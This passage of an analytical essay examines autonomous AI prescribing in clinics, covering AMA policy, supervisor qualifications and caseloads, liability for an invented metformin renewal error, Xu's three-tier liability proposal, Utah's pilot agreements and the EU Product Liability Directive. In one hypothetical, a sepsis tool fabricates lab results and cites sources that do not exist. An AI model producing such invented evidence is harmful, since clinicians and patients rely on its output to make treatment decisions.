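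The analogy therefore supports borrowing the safeguards, with tests after each update and a much faster way to stop the system. It doesn't support the final step, giving software a nurse practitioner's independence for meeting the same requirements. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) like the licensing idea but doubt whether medical boards could develop the expertise to apply it. They also point out that licensing leaves open who would be responsible for the AI's decisions.

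Some physicians and investors would question whether a human supervisor helps at all. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a *JAMA* viewpoint which argued that, for work that consists mainly of thinking, AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians or physicians working with AI. This is a prediction, and the people who wrote it include the investor Vinod Khosla and the head of a health AI company. If it proved correct for some task, there would be no case for having a supervisor approve each decision, but there would still be a case for having someone who could stop the system.

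### What the AMA has adopted

*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) is a proposed resolution that Roxanne Tyroch, a physician, submitted in March to the American Medical Association's (AMA) section for private practice. Members often submit resolutions that never become AMA policy, and press reports don't always make the difference clear. The resolution would have the AMA write two model laws. One would declare that AI must not replace a physician in prescribing or managing care, and the other would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling licences for AI "providers". The second seems aimed at the wrong body, since states issue licences and the federation doesn't. The ban wouldn't prevent a state from passing the Cicero bill.

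The AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, adopted a resolution on 9 June. According to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), the AMA must campaign for laws requiring that AI tools "be used at the direction of the treating physician" and have auditable safety data. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* adds that the AMA will press for audits of AI-driven clinical review tools, both regularly and after significant changes to a model, which would help with oversight of updated models.

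In November, the American Medical Association (AMA) announced new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". Its press release describes a clear line between AI as a supporting tool and the practice of medicine. This is a professional association's position and doesn't bind any state. It also doesn't fully address the proposals it seems to be responding to. Cicero would license a company as a new type of provider, and Bressman and colleagues compare AI to nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as to physicians. The AMA would presumably oppose those licences too, but the claim that AI is not a physician is easier to defend than the claim that it should not be licensed for anything.

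### How the licensing position fits the October framework

A month before the licensing announcement, the AMA had released its agentic AI framework, under which AI has to earn clinical authority through evidence. For the lisinopril renewal, the framework's four topics would work out like this:

- *Function*: the software renews one drug at an unchanged dose for stable adults at this clinic.
- *Evidence and risk*: the clinic looks at how well the software performs on patients like its own, and examines it more strictly if a failure could do serious harm.
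- *Authority and oversight*: the clinic writes down what the software may send and what human or institutional oversight it needs.
- *Accountability*: the clinic assigns responsibility according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

Kallur notes that the AMA wants clinics to revisit the second and third topics often. A clinic could therefore reduce or expand what it permits the AI to do, depending on the AI's recent performance.

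The best way to reconcile the two positions is to distinguish permission from a licence. Otherwise, if authority depends on evidence, enough evidence should eventually earn an AI the physician's licence that the AMA has ruled out. A clinic can permit software to renew lisinopril prescriptions and withdraw that permission the next day, while the clinic and its physicians remain answerable for the result. A licence would let the AI, or its owner, practise in its own right. On this reading, no amount of evidence would earn an AI a licence, because the AMA's objection is about who is answerable, not how well the AI performs.

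The June policy requires direction from the *treating* physician. That works for a clinic with a doctor in charge, but less well for a service like Doctronic's, which some patients use because they have no treating physician. The AMA's standing policy adds that, with few exceptions, a "qualified human" should be in the loop and able to override the AI. The October framework is looser because it allows institutional oversight. If the software sent a renewal that no doctor had seen, under a general protocol signed in advance, the framework could permit it if the evidence were good, but the June policy would permit it only if the protocol counted as direction. The AMA needs to settle this because the case is already common in proposals for autonomous prescribing.

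### What a supervisor would need

Each model depends on someone who does the daily supervision, and the proposals are vaguest about that person.

| Proposal | Qualifications | Caseload | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrell and colleagues | Physician at the practice, in the same specialty, with training in oversight | Left to the physician | Physician can switch functions off; a regulator can revoke the protocol |
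| Bressman and colleagues | Left to guidance for each function | No number | Hospital can deactivate it; a board can suspend the licence |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Human clinicians review the trial cases | No number | Licence lapses without renewal |
| Cicero Institute | Medical director with a state physician's licence | No number in the definition of the role | Not part of that definition |
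| AMA policy and framework | Licensed physician who could do the work without AI | No number | Physician can override outputs; the clinic decides the rest |

The AMA sets the clearest standard for qualifications. A physician who couldn't decide on a prescription renewal herself is unlikely to notice a bad decision by the software. But the standard is restrictive, since it excludes nurse practitioners who renew lisinopril every day, and it covers only medical skill. Morrell and colleagues would add training in overseeing the product, but they don't specify what the training should contain, who should provide it or whether supervisors need a licence of their own.

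A rough caseload limit is easy to calculate. Suppose a doctor supervises renewals for eight hours a day. The software escalates 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did in its first five months. She spends five minutes on each escalation and two minutes on each order in a one-in-ten sample of the rest. She could keep up with about 310 requests a day, and escalations would take roughly nine-tenths of her time. If the service grew to 1,000 requests a day without hiring anyone, she would have only about 70 seconds for each escalated patient after checking the sample. A permit that specified only the sample size would not account for most of her work.

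Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants medical boards to require records of when clinicians intervene, override or reject AI output. Those records would at least show if a supervisor never did any of these, but they couldn't show whether she was right to accept the output.

The supervisor also needs the power to stop the whole service at once, including at night, without first asking anyone who would lose money from the shutdown. The Cicero bill looks weakest here. Its medical director oversees scope, safety protocols, escalation and quality, but the company appoints her, and the definition of her role doesn't mention a power to suspend the service. A state could fix this by letting her halt the software on her own authority, requiring her to tell the board the same day, and barring the company from dismissing her for it. She may also fear a lawsuit if she rejects the AI's advice and it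 turns out to be right. On 9 November the AMA adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for physicians who decline to follow an AI tool, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. That would protect her when she overrides a single recommendation, but she would also need protection when she stops a service that hundreds of patients rely on for their tablets.

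## Who is accountable when a patient is harmed

If software renews a prescription and the drug injures the patient, a court may make the supervising physician pay even though she deserves little of the blame. Legal liability is one of several kinds of accountability, and different people can be accountable in different ways.

Moral responsibility depends on what a person knew and could have done. A doctor who approves a bad prescription renewal in ten seconds deserves some blame, but if her clinic allows only ten seconds, whoever set that limit probably deserves more.

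Professional discipline is about whether a clinician is fit to practise. A licensing board can suspend the clinician, but it can't compensate the patient and usually has no power over a software company.

*Institutional duty* is what a clinic or hospital owes its patients as an organisation. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, an opinion piece, lists careful purchasing, local testing and staff training as parts of this duty. AMA's *Implement health AI first decide who's accountable* recommends a leadership group that includes the heads of nursing, quality and operations, who delegate tasks within their own areas. That arrangement helps after an injury only if the hospital recorded who was supposed to watch for which problem.

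*Legal liability* is the duty to compensate the patient, and most claims over clinical AI would use one of these doctrines:

- *Negligence*: a person or organisation that owed the patient reasonable care failed to provide it, and the failure caused the injury.
- *Product liability*: a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product. Under *strict* liability, the patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.
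- *Employer's liability*: an employer pays for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

FDA authorisation doesn't settle any of these claims by itself; a doctor can use an authorised product negligently, for example. DiMe's *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and AI era* explains that regulation of an AI tool and clinical accountability for its use fall under different frameworks.

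### One bad renewal under three kinds of review

Suppose a 66-year-old man has taken metformin for diabetes for years. His former family doctor prescribed it, and software at his current clinic handles renewals. In March, a hospital blood test shows that his kidney function has fallen so low that the drug's label forbids its use. The hospital sends the result to the clinic, but the software reads an older, normal test. It asks him whether anything has changed, he says no, and it proposes a 90-day renewal, which goes through. Six weeks later he develops lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that metformin can cause when the kidneys fail, and he spends two weeks in intensive care.

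Metformin is on Doctronic's drug list in Utah. Under the company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the software asks patients whether they have had the appropriate laboratory tests. A patient could truthfully answer yes without knowing the results.

The table shows how his claims would probably look under ordinary US principles, although state laws differ.

| Defendant | Physician approves every order | Physician reads one in ten afterwards | No reviewer |
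|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Possible, but it will point to her approval | Stronger | Probably the main defendant |
| Supervising physician | Strong | Weak if she never saw the order | None, unless her name is on the prescription |
| Clinic | Strong, as her employer and for how it organised the work | Strong, for choosing to send unread orders | Possible, but he must show that the clinic itself was careless |
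| Original prescriber | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Under prior review, the physician faces the most legal risk. A careful doctor checks kidney function before renewing metformin, and the new result was in the record. She could say the software misled her, but the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, a policy report from November 2024, warns that claiming not to understand an AI system will probably weaken a physician's defence. If the clinic employs her, it is liable for her negligence and for any schedule that gave her too little time.

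The patient could also claim that the developer's design was defective because the software didn't look for the newest test. The developer could argue that it hadn't sold a "product", since Xu notes that many US states still treat software ambiguously in product liability law. It could also rely on the *learned intermediary doctrine*, under which a manufacturer's duty to warn runs to the prescribing physician, who is supposed to weigh the risks for each patient. A line in the manual about checking recent tests might be enough of a warning. But the doctrine concerns warnings, so it might not defeat a claim about the design. If the software had gone through the FDA's premarket approval, federal law would block many state-law claims against the developer.

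The original prescriber faces little risk of liability, since his prescription was right when he wrote it. He might have been liable if he had received the March result and ignored it.

If the physician reads one order in ten, there is a 90% chance that she never saw the order that harmed the patient. The patient would then have to challenge her supervision as a whole, for instance by showing that she had found out-of-date tests in orders she sampled earlier and let the service continue. If she did read his order the next morning and missed the error, her legal position is much worse. The injury took six weeks to develop, so a phone call that day would probably have prevented it. The developer would have trouble using the learned intermediary doctrine, because no physician acted as an intermediary between the software and the patient.

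If no one reviews the AI's decisions, a harmed patient may find it harder to win compensation, even though the developer seems the obvious defendant. Software isn't an employee, so the clinic may have no negligent employee to answer for. The patient would have to prove that the clinic chose or monitored the software carelessly, or that the software was defective. If the prescription carries a physician's name, the patient could also argue that the physician was careless to lend her name without checking the prescription. Utah's promise not to discipline named prescribers wouldn't block that claim, because it binds only the state's licensing division.

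How much a patient can collect also depends on state rules for dividing damages. Suppose, in the prior review case, a jury awards $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the clinic and 10% to the physician. Some states would let the patient collect the full amount from any of them. In Utah, each pays only its own share, so if the developer had gone bankrupt, the patient would lose $600,000.

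Any account of how courts would assign liability is a prediction, because there is no well-known ruling on an injury from clinical AI that acted without a clinician's approval. A lower court could have ruled without attracting attention, and many malpractice claims settle before judgment. In 2025, a speaker quoted in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* described the lack of clear precedents as a malpractice risk for physicians who follow AI recommendations.

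Courts are still changing the older doctrines too. Xu discusses *Himes v. Somatics*, a 2024 medical device case that didn't involve AI. The California Supreme Court kept the learned intermediary doctrine but made it easier for patients to prove that a poor warning caused their injury. A patient no longer has to show that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's decision, only that the doctor would have passed it on and a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. That reasoning is difficult to apply to an unread renewal, because there is no doctor to pass on the warning.

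### Whether liability should follow control

The AMA has long held that liability should fall on whoever is "best positioned to know the AI system risks" and to prevent the harm. One reason is fairness, since it seems wrong to make people pay for errors they could neither foresee nor stop. Another is incentives, because the threat of paying makes people more careful only about things they can change.

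Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer could fix the metformin fault for $50,000 by making the software look for the newest kidney test. Alternatively, doctors could open the laboratory record for every renewal. At 30 seconds each, 100,000 renewals a year would take about 830 hours, which would cost $125,000 at $150 an hour, and the doctors would still miss some errors. If the doctors are liable, the developer has little reason to make the cheaper and better fix.

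The AMA concludes that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, carry suitable insurance, and put this in their agreements with users. On 9 November 2026 it adopted a broader policy. According to NewsBreak, the policy is that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the physician, should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere. But in its 2024 report it also holds physicians responsible for choosing and using products appropriately, so the physician who ignored the March result could still be held responsible.

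Three days later, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards released a report that the AMA titles *AI and the Practice of Medicine: Examining Accountability and Responsibility in the AI Era*. According to the announcement, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026), the report sets out priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. It is a record of a joint forum, so it doesn't change the law or either organisation's policy. The federation's involvement could still matter because its member boards discipline physicians.

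The control principle is less clear when several parties had control. Suppose the software read the old test because the clinic's technicians had connected it to an archive of past results. The developer would blame the technicians. The clinic would reply that the instructions were unclear and that the software should have rejected a test more than a year old. Both could have foreseen and prevented the problem, so a court would probably divide the liability. That seems a fair way to split the cost between two companies, but a poor way to decide whom an injured patient has to sue, because the patient can't see how either of them set up the software.

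In other cases, the reviewer could not have detected the fault. Suppose the hospital never sent the March result. The physician reads the order carefully, sees a normal test from the previous year and approves the order. A negligence claim against her would probably fail unless a careful doctor would have insisted on a newer test. The hospital is a more natural defendant because it didn't send the result.

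The developer couldn't have known about this result either, but it could foresee that some records would be incomplete. It could have required a recent kidney test for every metformin renewal. Anyone who applies the control principle therefore has to decide whether a party must have been able to foresee this error, or only errors of this kind. The second reading makes more sense for software, because its designers decide in advance how to handle thousands of patients. This doesn't mean the developer should always pay. A strict testing rule would leave some patients without tablets, and a court might reasonably find that the developer had balanced the risks sensibly. The patient could then get no compensation from the developer or the clinic, as can already happen when a careful human doctor makes the same mistake.

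### A proposal that ties liability to autonomy

Xu's three-tier proposal turns the control principle into a rule. The less meaningful human review a system gets, the more its developer is liable.

| Tier | What the software does | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarises records, drafts routine messages, sorts appointments | The hospital or clinic |
| 2 | Recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a clinician must approve | Clinician and developer, in proportion |
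| 3 | Acts on the patient without meaningful human review | The developer first, under strict liability |

At the third tier, the patient would sue the developer, which could then recover money from the clinic or anyone else who contributed to the harm. This solves much of the problem of shared control, because the companies have to argue about the archive among themselves. Xu considered a no-fault compensation fund instead, but worried that it would weaken developers' incentive to make their products safe.

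If a clinic switched from prior review to sampling, the metformin software would move from the second tier to the third. Much of the physician's liability would shift to the developer, although the software was the same. This follows from the control principle, but it also gives developers a reason to insist that some clinician click "approve", however little she reads. Xu tries to prevent this by counting only meaningful oversight. If clinicians accept more than 95% of a system's output across a large enough number of cases, this would trigger a mandatory review of whether the system belongs in the third tier.

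The 95% trigger is provisional. If physicians agreed with Legion Health's software 98.5% of the time, the software would pass Utah's test for ending prior review but also trigger Xu's review for rubber-stamping. A developer could therefore face stricter liability for improving its product enough to earn 96% acceptance. The rate at which clinicians reject planted errors would be a better trigger.

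At the second tier, the developer takes on part of the liability if the output passes a three-part test:

1. It was factually wrong and could cause real harm, in the view of at least two of three experts.
2. It was deceptive, for instance because it cited a source that doesn't exist.
3. A competent clinician could not reasonably have checked it in normal working conditions.

In one of Xu's hypothetical cases, a sepsis tool recommends antibiotics based on lab results it has invented, which show a patient's lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, rising from 2.1 to 3.8. A clinician gives the antibiotics, and the patient develops a serious bowel infection. Xu would make the developer share the liability.

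The metformin error would probably not meet the test, because the software used a real but out-of-date result and Xu excludes output that merely leaves out relevant evidence. A busy doctor would find the old kidney result no easier to catch than the invented lactate, since she has to open the laboratory record in both cases. The test identifies one alarming kind of error well, but it would leave physicians with most of the liability for less alarming ones. It would be better to drop the deception requirement and ask whether the developer could have prevented the error more easily than the reviewer could have caught it.

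Developers could reduce their risk of liability at the second tier through a *safe harbor*. A court would presume that the product was not defective if the developer met eight conditions, including independent testing, monitoring after sale, and studies of how clinicians use the product under realistic conditions. The patient could still rebut the presumption. One condition is publishing how often the software produces deceptive errors, but no standard benchmark for this exists. Xu therefore says the safe harbor should not yet serve as a complete defence.

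The scheme depends on records. Xu wants a tamper-evident log of the model version, the sources retrieved, the input and the output. In the metformin case, the log would show which kidney test the software had read and whether the newer one was available to it. Without that evidence, a court couldn't tell a design fault from a bad connection at the clinic.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

A *liability sink* is a person who absorbs the legal consequences of failures that others controlled. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, use an older term from Elish and Hwang, "liability sponge", and describe how a clinic could create one. The clinic buys software that is fast and, according to research, more accurate than doctors, and makes its physicians controllers who validate or flag the output. Because checking takes less time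 than a full assessment, the clinic gives each physician more patients, and soon she has time only to agree. If the software makes a mistake, she could bear the legal consequences because she approved the output.

This arrangement lets the clinic treat more patients and the developer point to the physician's signature, and both may avoid part of the cost of the error. Her employer's insurer may pay the patient, but US law requires it to report any payment made on her behalf to a federal database, which hospitals must check before they let her practise there. Later employers may see that record, even though the clinic's schedule caused the mistake.

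Giorgetti and colleagues expect the EU AI Act to affect liability even though the Act doesn't regulate liability directly. More involvement in a decision generally means a larger share of responsibility, so a hospital that assigns physicians to oversee a system also identifies possible defendants. Giorgetti and colleagues want courts to ask whether the physician actually had the conditions for meaningful oversight, and the experiments on reviewers support that position.

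Many physicians want a named person to remain responsible. In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, argues that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions" because even routine care requires someone to recognise when a case isn't routine. Becker's Hospital Review adds that a human decision-maker prevents silent failures and leaves a record of how the decision was made. A speaker in the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* warns that replacing physicians' decisions with those of autonomous agents would break down the relationship between physicians and patients.

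Making a named physician responsible also makes it easier for an injured patient to get compensation, because she usually has malpractice insurance and courts know how to judge her conduct. The patient can win by showing that a careful doctor would have checked his kidneys, without proving anything about how the software works. If nobody is responsible for the individual decision, he may have to sue a software company over its product's design.

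The two positions are compatible if whoever answers to the patient doesn't always have to pay in the end. A clinic could give each patient a named physician who must explain what happened and put it right. The clinic would compensate the patient, then recover money from the developer if the product was at fault. The physician would be personally responsible only for errors she had the time and information to catch. If she had neither, naming her would give the patient someone to sue but wouldn't help prevent the injury.

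### What companies and Utah have agreed to

The developer of IDx-DR accepts liability for its autonomous software. In Robeznieks's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*, the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, says that because a doctor is liable for a diagnosis, a company that claims its AI does a specialist's work "has to assume liability" too.

 

The promise is easier to make for an eye test than for a chatbot, because an insurer can estimate the cost from the test's known miss rate. Even with the promise, a patient whose disease the software misses would not automatically receive compensation, because the company could argue that the product worked as well as its label claimed and was not defective. A contract with a clinic also mainly protects the clinic and its doctors, since the patient usually isn't a party to it.

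Nolan reports that Doctronic claims its malpractice policy ensures the AI is held to the same legal standards as a doctor. An insurance policy can't ensure this alone, because it pays when the insured company is legally liable, and a court decides which standard applies. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. US courts often refuse to enforce advance waivers of liability for negligent medical care, but the terms may still deter patients from consulting a lawyer.

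A state that permits autonomous prescribing should set a minimum for insurance coverage that rises with the number of patients, because one software fault can injure many of them. Many US physicians carry insurance that pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. Those limits suit a doctor, who rarely injures several patients in the same way in one year. But if software with the same limits received a faulty update that injured 20 patients, each with a $1 million claim, the insurance would cover $3 million of the $20 million, or $150,000 per patient, and a young company might not be able to pay the rest.

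Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets no such minimum, although it requires the company to have the financial resources to operate responsibly. Its terms on remedies are otherwise favourable to patients:

- The agreement doesn't waive or change any legal remedy available to a person whom the AI harms.
- The company is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service.
- The company must protect the AI office and the licensing division from claims arising from its work.
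- Within 30 days of the agreement's end, the company must report any harm to users and any legal action over the pilot.

The agreement preserves the remedies the law already provides, but it doesn't prohibit the company from asking patients to give some of them up. Utah could prevent this with one sentence banning such disclaimers. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's agreement doesn't waive liability or legal remedies either.

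### What changes in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly includes software and AI, as Xu notes, whether they are built into a device or delivered over the internet. Liability is strict, so the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that anyone was careless.

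Several other changes would help the man on metformin if he lived in the EU and the software were new:

- A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once he has presented a plausible claim. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he may need to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.
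- The developer can be liable for a defect that arises from its own later update, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety.
- The developer can't exclude its liability to him by contract, so a disclaimer like Doctronic's would not work against such a claim.

He therefore wouldn't have to explain why the model chose the older test. If the clinic's technicians were partly to blame, he could still recover the full amount from the developer, which could then seek a contribution from the clinic. A clinic that substantially modified the software outside the developer's control could become liable as a manufacturer.

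Under the directive, courts also presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement, such as one in the AI Act, meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Once the Act's duties for medical devices begin in 2028, a developer whose software lacked the required means of human oversight could be fined, and the patient could more easily prove a claim against the developer.

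Negligence claims against physicians and hospitals still depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, but listed it for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it saw little prospect of agreement. A November 2025 World Health Organization survey, cited by Becker's Hospital Review, found that only four countries in the organization's European region had liability standards for AI errors.

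Older products stay under the old rules. Each EU country also has to put the directive into its own law, so patients in countries that do this late may have to wait for some of these benefits. Developers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country removes it. That defence wouldn't help much with the metformin error, because developers already know that medical records can be out of date.
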